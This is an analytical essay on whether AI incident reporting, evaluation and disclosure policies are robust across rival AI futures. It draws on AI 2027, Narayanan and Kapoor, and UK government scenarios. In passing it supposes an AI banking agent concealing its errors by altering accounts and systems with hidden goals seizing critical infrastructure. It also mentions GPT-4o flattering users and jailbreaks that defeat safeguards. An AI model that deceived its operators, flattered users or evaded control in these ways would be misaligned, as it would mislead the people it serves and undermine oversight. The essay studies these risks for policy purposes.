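# Information-generating AI policies and the claim that they are robust across scenarios

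## Rival AI futures and the policies meant to tell them apart

An information-generating policy is a rule or programme whose main product is knowledge about AI systems and their effects. Some authors call it an "evidence-seeking policy". The usual examples are incident reporting, evaluation and disclosure. Incident reporting means telling an authority or the public about an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Evaluation is structured testing of what a system can do or tends to do. Disclosure is the release of information that a developer would otherwise keep to itself. People who agree on little else in AI policy often support all three. One reason they give is that nobody knows how AI will develop, and these policies would help in any case because they show which future is arriving. Judging that argument requires knowing what the possible futures are and why it matters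 which one comes.

### Two views of where AI is heading

The normal-technology view is that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their slow adoption by people and organisations. A laboratory can speed up invention, but not the time a hospital needs to check a tool for safety or a firm needs to rearrange its work. When factories electrified, the gains took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to appear in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign whole factories around the production line. On this view people remain in control of AI, and the gravest risks are familiar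 ones such as inequality and the concentration of power. A normal technology can still have large effects, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compared AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. He defended the framework on the condition that no discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself.

The rapid-takeoff view is that this discontinuity is close, and that AI will automate AI research and then advance far faster than institutions can respond. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) describes this in a detailed scenario and predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic, a leading AI developer, defines in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic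 adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay in Asterisk, members of both camps agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if strong AGI came into use within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether it is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would take a long feedback loop with the real world,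 while the *AI 2027* side expects automated research to get there quickly. This is a dispute about facts, so evidence could in principle settle it. It may not in practice, because Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect the differences in worldview to persist even as evidence accumulates.

### Why the two views call for opposite policies

Open-weight models are one example. Their developers publicly release the weights, which are the numerical parameters that training produces, so anyone can download the models and modify them.

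If AI is a normal technology, open release reduces risk. It prevents a few firms from controlling the market, gives defenders and outside researchers access to capable systems, and keeps thousands of products from depending on one model and sharing its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that last danger to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

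If a takeoff is coming, the same release spreads the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards by further training. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A hazardous ability that first appeared in a closed model could therefore be available for download within a year.

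The rapid-takeoff camp instead favours restrictions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed options that include a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models and a cap on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate their own research. On the normal-technology view, such restrictions make matters worse because they leave power and expertise with a handful of companies. A compromise that partly restricts open release would not help much, since it would give up some of the resilience and contain only some of the danger.

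### Officials who plan for several futures

Governments have begun to plan for several possible AI futures without committing to one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science on 15 June 2026, describes five scenarios for how AI development and its effects could unfold. The office built them from six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It left out any action by the UK government so that officials can assess how a proposed policy would fare in each scenario.

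| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption and modest job losses; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Open models nearly catch up with closed ones; malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with humans still involved in most tasks and shared safety standards among allies |
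| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Systems are mostly safe but displace large numbers of workers; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems |

In the first two rows, Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but Open Frontier scores 5 for distribution against Slow Burn's 3, and 2 for security against Slow Burn's 4. So wide access to models can do serious damage even when progress is slow. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes similar damage in one ending of its "Plateau" scenario, where hackers use modified open models to overwhelm small companies and local governments. Testing a policy against two worldviews is therefore not enough, because a policy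 that suits both could still fail in a world that neither camp is focused on.

The UK office attaches no likelihoods to its scenarios. It also says that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, which is in tension with the case for gathering information. The claim seems right about the future as a whole, but it is too strong if it means that officials can never learn which of two described scenarios the world is starting to resemble. The office itself lists early warning among the uses of its work.

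### Robustness is different from agreement

A robust policy helps, or at least does no harm, in every scenario considered. Narayanan and Kapoor use nearly the same definition in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they call for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. A policy with no benefits in any scenario would meet this standard as long as it did no harm. People who recommend a policy as robust usually mean something stronger, that it does some good in every scenario, so it helps to ask which of the two they have shown.

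Robustness is also easy to confuse with acceptability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the two, and ask policymakers to seek both policies that people with a wide range of values can accept and policies that still work if their assumptions are mistaken. Robustness depends on what a policy would do in each world, regardless of what people think of it.

A policy can have every camp's support without being robust across scenarios. Suppose every camp backs a rule giving developers a year to report serious incidents. If AI changes society over decades, the delay does little harm. If takeoff happens within months, the first reports arrive after the decisions they should have informed, and officials who relied on the rule are worse off than if they had demanded faster reporting. Conversely, a disclosure requirement might do good in all five UK scenarios even though the companies that bear its cost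 oppose it.

Much of the evidence that information policies are robust comes from agreement. In the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps endorse transparency, auditing and reporting. Their agreement is informative because each camp has thought hard about a different future and found no objection to these policies there. But two camps can share a mistake, and neither has examined every scenario.

### Incident reporting, evaluation and disclosure

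In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents to include both events that caused harm and "near misses" that could have. Companies, employees, users or victims may report incidents to a regulator, another public body or an independent database. Who can report affects what a system covers, because different people see different things. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. Wei and Heim find that few systems manage both learning and accountability, because learning depends on people reporting mistakes, and they will hesitate to report to a body that can fine them.

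Early reports of AI incidents will be rough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that a first report require only what whoever files it can reasonably supply, such as the system, how it was in use, the kind and approximate size of the harm and the suspected cause, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. Enough of these reports could help show whether harms come mainly from people using AI for their own ends, as the normal-technology view predicts, or whether systems increasingly act against the wishes of those who run them. Present records are a poor guide to this. The public AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so its contents depend on what the press chooses to cover. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reasonably suggests that officials treat media coverage as an early-warning signal and not as a measure of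 how much harm is occurring.

Evaluations can provide information before anything goes wrong. Developers, outside organisations and government bodies test AI models and report the results to the developer, a government or the public. Evaluations seem best suited to measuring how close AI is to automating AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures of roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Despite this rise, the two camps still interpret such results differently. Narayanan and Kapoor object that tests favour what is easy to score. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practise law. They would rather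 give professionals a finished product and measure whether it improves their work. An evaluation programme would need both kinds of test to persuade both camps.

Disclosure covers how a company trains its models, what safety measures it applies, and what its unreleased models can do, none of which outsiders can find by testing a released product. Developers may publish this information or give it to an authority in confidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats disclosure as one remedy for such gaps, alongside third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure could show whether a takeoff has begun inside a company before the public sees any product of it. For example, Anthropic has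 volunteered that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Only the company could have produced this figure, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

None of these policies directly changes what developers do. That requires a lever, meaning a legal, commercial or political way of changing what developers or users do in response to information. Examples include a regulator's power to fine, a large customer's ability to cancel a contract, and voters' ability to punish a government that ignores a scandal. One of the pacing proposals by Lifland and colleagues combines information with a lever. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust the lever, which is the minimum share of computing power that companies must devote to serving outside customers.

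### The evidence dilemma

Information policies are appealing in large part because of the evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting for evidence risks acting too late. If a government banned open-weight models today and the Slow Burn scenario followed, it might find by 2030 that it had weakened competition to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen. Waiting for proof could leave it too late for ordinary legislation in the Take-Off scenario, where the leading systems outperform human experts at nearly everything from 2029.

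Narayanan and Kapoor reject the textbook approach of weighing the two errors by their probabilities, because AI risk offers neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude. Recent experience gives their doubt some support. In a November 2026 update based largely on a METR report, Lifland and colleagues calculate from the report that AI has sped up AI progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. The episode can also support the opposite lesson, that a good measurement can shift a forecast quickly when someone is able to make one.

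Information-generating policies seem like a solution because they let a government act early while committing it only to learning. Some authors would add if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition appears.

The claim is that incident reporting, evaluation and disclosure are robust policies because, in every scenario, they reveal which future is arriving and so improve later decisions. The first objection is that information helps little unless somebody has the power to act on it or has committed in advance to doing so. The second is that gathering or releasing information can do harm in some scenarios, in which case the policies are not robust.

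## The view that learning makes these policies robust

In the last part of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for information policies by rejecting two ways a government could deal with uncertainty about the future of AI. It could compromise between the two camps, or it could weight each camp's predictions by their probability.

### Choosing without odds

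Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise fails because the two futures call for opposite policies, as with open-weight models. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, so it requires no such compromise. Officials still have to balance the interests of AI companies against those of outsiders, but they would have to do so even if everyone agreed about the future.

To weigh policies by the odds, a government multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has sound probabilities for AI risk. They also doubt the values, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction on AI would forgo, and they think a restriction might even make a catastrophe more likely. The total also depends on moral views. Someone who counts every future person whom extinction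 would prevent from living can assign extinction a loss that outweighs everything else. Some policies, such as requiring a licence to build AI models, also limit people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Funding defences against AI attacks does not, and it is unclear what number would capture the difference.

Despite these objections, a government cannot entirely avoid judging the odds of a takeoff. If it permits open-weight models, it is acting as though a takeoff is unlikely or distant, whether or not it states a probability. A robust policy is attractive because it is worth having whatever the odds, so nobody has to settle them first. This helps a government decide which policies to start with, but not how much to spend on them.

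Narayanan and Kapoor think officials can reduce the uncertainty even if they cannot remove it. They want governments to fund research on neglected questions, such as how malicious users actually employ AI, and to support joint studies by researchers who disagree. More ambitiously, they propose making evidence gathering a "first-rate goal", which means judging every AI policy by what people would learn from it as well as by its benefits and risks. This test informs the argument over open release but does not settle it, because outsiders can study open-weight models, while developers can more easily monitor how people use closed ones.

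### Policies that both camps accept

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which is society's capacity to deal with harm, and sort the policies that promote it into four groups. They call three of the groups "no regret" policies, meaning that these will help however AI develops. Information policies are only part of these three groups.

| "No regret" group | Policies that mainly produce information | Other policies |
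|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | Support for a free press | Support for fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks; transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems | Technical expertise in government; international cooperation; AI literacy |
| Direct interventions | Early warning systems; incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Defences against known AI risks; incentives for defenders to adopt AI |

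The remaining group includes open model releases and other ways of promoting competition. These would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously for now, while governments improve their readiness to change course.

The *AI 2027* side accepts much of the "no regret" list despite disagreeing deeply with Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without first aligning it with human values. In a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agreed that governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They wanted independent auditors to examine systems both during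 and at the end of training, and companies to publish detailed reasons for believing their systems are safe. They also supported stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government.

Both camps also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI inside a company without outsiders knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to slow this, but they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that companies should quickly share information on capabilities, safety methods and incidents with the public.

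This kind of agreement predates the joint essay. In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* despite their differences over AI regulation. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* adds two more supporters of outside scrutiny: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who worries about AI risk, and Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of such worries.

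The main reason these people give for transparency is that it makes AI development safer and easier to oversee. They address finding out which future is coming separately, in the conclusion of the joint essay, where the two camps call for metrics that would distinguish their two futures before either arrives and say they are working on some. This may be difficult, since their forecasts for the next few years largely overlap. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that people with opposed views see immediate uses for transparency, but weaker evidence that they expect it to reveal who is right.

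### California's plan to learn first

Californian policymakers and their advisers have relied more openly on learning. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked a group of academics what to do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues point out that experts disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that partial evidence supports each view. Some experts think dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control are decades away, while others think they could cause serious harm within months.

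Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend mechanisms that "actively and frequently generate evidence", rather than trying to decide between these experts. The mechanisms are public disclosure, access for outside researchers and adverse event reporting (the medical term for incident reporting). California then passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, in 2025. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

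Ziosi and colleagues (2026) gave the clearest statement of the law's purpose a year later in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that SB 53 aims to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies. They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and list remaining work, including a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Anthropic, a company that such rules would bind, makes a similar proposal in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It presents disclosure as an interim step while industry, governments and academics work out safety standards and evaluation methods, which could take months or years.

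On this reasoning, much of a disclosure law's value comes from the laws that follow it. If none follow, the disclosure law may still have been worth passing for another reason.

These endorsements are also not fully independent, so it would be a mistake to count each document as a separate confirmation. Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and *Trust but Verify*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, was also in the writing group for the Carnegie report. Narayanan reviewed a draft of the California report.

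### Three arguments for the same policies

People who defend information policies as robust tend to conflate three arguments. The harmlessness argument is that these policies do no harm in any scenario. The direct-benefit argument is that they do some good in every scenario, regardless of what anyone learns about the future. The learning argument is that they improve later choices by revealing which scenario the world is in. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

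Bommasani, Singer and colleagues put the harmlessness argument in economic terms. An industry is at the "Pareto frontier" when it cannot do better on one value without doing worse on another. They believe AI companies have not reached this point and could disclose much more with little or no loss of privacy, security or innovation. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and very little of it is personal. But the argument depends on careful policy design. Before publishing a specific vulnerability, developers would have to warn whoever can fix it, and they might give commercially sensitive facts only to the government.

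Even low-cost policies cost money. The same report cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani, Singer and colleagues think the benefits are likely to be far larger. An information policy costs money in every scenario, so it needs some benefit in every scenario to count as robust.

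Disclosing information about AI models can have direct benefits. OpenAI's own tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the problem had they been able to check the testing. If a company finds that its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, prompt disclosure gives biosecurity officials time to prepare. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, often work on models from several developers, so a report about one model can protect users of the others. Governments that buy AI systems also need information about what they are buying.

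All of this can help even if nobody knows where AI is heading. A hospital warned about a faulty diagnostic tool can stop using it whether superhuman AI is one year away or fifty. The evidence for these benefits comes largely from other fields, such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also concede that the effects of transparency are often diffuse and hard to measure. Still, this argument seems the most secure of the three because it depends on the fewest assumptions about the future.

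The learning argument requires an information policy to produce an observation that would differ between scenarios, and to produce it before the government makes the choice that depends on it. There is certainly room to learn, since the California report cites a 2024 index on which major developers averaged just 15% for transparency about the downstream impact of their models, the lowest score of any area. Better figures on who uses AI, and for what, would help to show whether adoption is as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

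The learning argument can also be stated without probabilities, which matters for people who distrust them. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be how well policy *a* turns out in scenario *s*. A government that chooses blind picks one policy, *a*₀, and lives with it in every scenario. A government that learns the scenario first can pick whichever policy is best there, and the best policy is by definition at least as good as *a*₀:

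max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*a*₀, *s*) for every *s*.

So learning doesn't make the outcome worse in any scenario, provided that the information is free, correct and early enough, and the government can act on it. This is robustness in the strict sense, and it doesn't depend on how likely each scenario is.

If a programme to gather information costs money, it can leave a government worse off in some scenarios. Suppose a government permits open-weight models by default, and this is the right policy in the UK government's Slow Burn scenario, where progress is modest and security holds up. Learning that the world is in Slow Burn would then change nothing, and the government would still have paid for the information. A false alarm would be worse, because it could lead the government to abandon a policy that was working. In the Take-Off scenario, the same programme might be enormously valuable,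 because the government would learn that it needed to change a policy that had become dangerous.

Learning alone therefore produces a large gain in some scenarios and a small loss in others. The gain may be well worth the loss, but judging that requires some view of how likely the scenarios are, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to avoid. An information policy does not have this problem if, in the scenarios where the default was already right, its direct benefits are at least as large as its drawbacks, including occasional false alarms. The robustness of these policies depends more on their direct benefits than the usual emphasis on learning suggests.

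### Other policies that help in every scenario

About half of the "no regret" list consists of measures other than information policies. This counts against the stronger claim that only information policies are robust, which would leave a government unsure of the future with no other safe options. Kapoor and Narayanan develop the point in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

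Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is cyber defence. The early internet made new kinds of attack possible, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. Defenders responded with rewards for people who reported flaws, safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching. These measures protected computers wherever an attack came from. They want governments to extend such protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and others that cannot afford it, partly by using AI to search for weaknesses before attackers do.

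They make the same case for biosecurity. Companies that synthesise DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. Both measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Pandemic preparedness would help in even more scenarios, because it would also save lives in a natural outbreak.

The rapid-takeoff camp might reply that such defences will not hold against AI systems far more capable than people. Its members say in the joint Asterisk essay that they expect mechanisms of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. That is a reason to expect smaller benefits in Take-Off, but not to think that secure hospital software would make Take-Off worse. A policy that helps a great deal in four scenarios and a little in the fifth is still robust. Both camps also agree in the essay that nobody should give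 current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Such a rule would reduce risk on either view without teaching anyone anything about the future.

Some defences produce information as a by-product. For instance, rewarding people for reporting software flaws reveals flaws. But finding a flaw in a hospital's booking system provides very little evidence about whether AI is about to automate AI research.

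In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes robust decision-making, a method in which analysts examine policies across many scenarios and against several objectives. The method aims to improve decisions without trying to learn which future is coming. Lempert warns that the quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change. If he is right, a government can make itself considerably safer without reducing its uncertainty.

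Information policies are easier to adopt than many of the alternatives. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that resilience requires governments to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all of this. A disclosure law places most of the work on a few large companies. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that such requirements are easier to accept than direct regulation because they do not tell companies what they have to do. But ease of adoption does not make a policy robust, and it has not always been enough to get one adopted. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on the transparency, auditing and researcher protections that both camps supported.

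### What information adds

Cyber defence and pandemic preparedness do not reduce the uncertainty. A country that has secured its hospitals and can produce vaccines quickly still has to decide whether to permit open-weight models, and it cannot learn from its preparations which choice is right. Governments eventually face decisions with no robust option.

Information can help with these choices. Neither permitting open release nor banning it is robust, since each could do harm in one camp's future. But a government could permit open release now and restrict it if good evidence of a takeoff appeared, and that plan could do well in both futures.

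Narayanan and Kapoor need something like this for their own cautious support of open models. They rely on being ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes, which works only if somebody notices the change. Better defences cannot substitute for noticing it, though they could reduce the damage while officials decide what to do. People who expect a rapid takeoff could similarly support restrictions now and lift them if evidence of a takeoff failed to appear.

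The protection this gives depends on how easily a government can reverse its first choice. Open release is permanent, so a government that learns of a takeoff afterwards can restrict only later models. Restrictions can also be hard to undo if the companies that benefit from them become powerful enough to defend them.

The history of the internet shows how an early choice can become difficult to change. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the internet's designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Everybody could now see the weakness, but by the time the internet had become a commercial network, its security flaws were too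 deeply embedded to fix at the foundations.

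## The view that information without power to act changes little

The learning argument assumes that a government can act on what it learns. If it cannot, even perfect knowledge of which future is arriving will not change AI policy. People who raise this objection can accept that information is valuable when someone is ready to use it, but they argue that a reporting law does not by itself put anyone in that position.

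### From event to action

Suppose an AI agent working for a bank hides its own errors by altering the accounts. For this to affect AI policy, an employee first has to notice and record it. The bank then has to report it to someone outside, who has to work out that the agent concealed the errors and did not merely make them. Someone with the power to act has to believe this explanation and act before many other banks are using the same agent. The work that went into the report is wasted if the regulator never reads it.

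If each of these five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A law that made recording and reporting certain would raise this to about 51% (0.8³). But if nobody with the power to act would ever use it, the chain has no chance of succeeding, with or without the law.

An ignored report may still matter years later, when a legislature looks for evidence. That possibility offers some reassurance in the UK government's Slow Burn scenario but very little in Take-Off.

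### When disclosure changes behaviour

Older transparency laws provide evidence about the later steps. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, assessed eight American disclosure systems. They describe a cycle in which a law compels an organisation to release information, users take it in and change their behaviour, and the organisation notices and responds. A law has effects if behaviour changes, but it is effective only if the change serves the law's purpose. If shoppers read nutritional labels and switch to biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labelling has had an effect without preventing any heart disease.

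Fung and colleagues found that these laws generally work only when the information becomes "embedded" in the routines people already use to make decisions. Users have to want the information, receive it when and where they are choosing, and understand it. The organisation then has to care what they choose.

| What organisations had to disclose | Intended users | What those users could do | Rating by Fung and colleagues |
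|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Investors | Sell their shares | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Diners | Eat elsewhere | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, income and area | Community groups and bank regulators | Put pressure on banks; weigh the data when approving mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutritional content | Shoppers | Buy healthier food, if they understood the label | Moderately effective |
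| Releases of toxic chemicals | Residents and the wider public | Campaign or move away, though few did | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Workers | Little, since few could change jobs or conditions | Moderately effective |
| Hospital safety records | Patients | Little, since emergencies and insurance limited their choice | Ineffective |
| Planned factory closures | Workers and local communities | Look for other work 60 days early | Ineffective |

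The law on factory closures fits the objection best. A 1988 act of Congress requires large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a closure. The information was simple, but it did not create other jobs and often came too late for anyone to change the employer's mind. Labels on hazardous chemicals seem to have done more good through employers than through workers. Workers could seldom use the information, but employers chose the chemicals, and in one survey 30% of them had switched to safer ones.

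The power to act was not enough by itself either. Any shopper could put a packet back on the shelf, but most did not change their habits, partly because many found terms such as "saturated fat" confusing.

Eight mature and well-studied systems are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the same researchers judged both how embedded the information was and how well each law worked. Their findings were not much more favorable in a larger sample. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007) examined eighteen policies in the United States and abroad and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

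In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Fox (2007) questions the assumption that openness makes institutions accountable. Transparency works through shame, so exposure may not affect those who feel none. Fox distinguishes soft accountability, in which an institution has to answer for its conduct, from hard accountability, in which somebody can also impose a penalty. A law that makes an AI company publish a safety report creates some soft accountability. Whether the company also faces hard accountability depends on other laws and on how much its customers and investors care.

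### Rules that leave the response open

Several governments have written AI rules that they can revise as they learn. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent examples from the United States, China and the European Union. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. The EU can amend certain parts of its AI Act without passing a new one. But none of the four specifies what information would bring about a change. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding an AI application to its list of high-risk systems or removing one. President Trump revoked one of the four, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, in January 2025, but this resulted from an election rather than a discovery about AI.

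Kolt and colleagues do not think this openness is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency and a looser standard lets a regulator respond to something nobody foresaw. They worry more about timing. Regulators often put off a decision until the evidence is complete, and in tightly connected systems the harm may spread faster than the evidence accumulates. The harm from delay can then multiply rather than simply add up, as the downsides of acting early do. Kolt and colleagues suggest a regulator might have to tighten safety standards when interim tests show dangerous capabilities, without waiting for the final results.

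Discretion suits a regulator that is willing to act on the reports it receives, but it also means that no report obliges a reluctant regulator to decide anything.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, recommends that a policy's supporters look for missing links before it becomes law by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point they should ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives. If they cannot write such a story, that is a serious warning about the policy.

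One example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. It is set in the world of *AI 2027*, where a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does not help with this choice.

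The AI Futures Project accepts that someone might find this story implausible and worry more about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts could still hold OpenBrain liable. It also accepts that liability might be one useful part of a larger package. The project warns against becoming too attached to a single scenario, and adds that one good story does not make a policy good overall.

The project did not try the test on a disclosure rule, but the same story can be used for it. Suppose the law requires OpenBrain to tell a federal office within a week what Agent-4 can do and why its developers doubt that it is safe. The office now knows that a takeoff has begun, which is the result expected under the learning argument. If the office can only file the report or pass it on, OpenBrain faces the same choice as before. The president might want to order a halt but would have the same fear of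 DeepCent. To get a better outcome, the writer has to add something else, such as an agreement with China or a legal power that officials are willing to use.

*AI 2027* describes a similar disclosure. A whistleblower leaks the evidence about Agent-4 to the press, the public is alarmed, and the government puts officials on a committee that oversees the company, so the leak does give the government a way to act. The story then has two endings. The committee slows the work down in one and lets it continue in the other, although its members have the same information in both.

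The disclosure rule works better if AI develops more slowly. If a hospital reports that an AI-enabled device is missing strokes, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use its existing powers over unsafe medical devices. The less AI resembles an ordinary product, the less likely it is that a suitable power already exists. So a disclosure rule that comes with no new powers to act may be harmless in every scenario but do the least good in the one where its supporters most want a warning.

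### Reports to regulators that can act

Aviation is a common model for AI incident reporting. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system collects voluntary reports of near misses and other safety incidents. People who report are protected from FAA penalties, such as the suspension of a flying certificate, and outsiders see only anonymised versions of the reports. These protections make the reporting step much more likely to succeed, but the power to act on safety problems comes from the FAA's separate authority to order repairs or ground a type of aircraft.

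Investigators connect information to action by working out what went wrong. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that transport boards look for root causes and that safety measures then draw on their findings. It recommends an independent agency to do the same for AI.

American pilots have always sent these reports to a system that operates alongside a powerful regulator, so aviation's record cannot show what reporting would achieve without one. Regulators also don't always use the power they have. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash in Indonesia in October 2018. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after a second crash in Ethiopia and after many other countries had already grounded it.

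The FDA likewise collects side-effect reports, which drug manufacturers must submit and doctors and patients may submit voluntarily. Information about side effects sometimes leads to action. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academics investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. Their work led the FDA to issue warnings and change drug labels.

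Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, shows how the step of understanding can fail. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, about five years after it went on sale, when a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. Heart attacks are common in older people, many of whom take painkillers, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. Even many reports of such cases could not have shown whether the drug was the cause without a comparison group. Gailmard and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with AI, because officials can learn little about risk from a count of incidents unless they also know how often people use the system.

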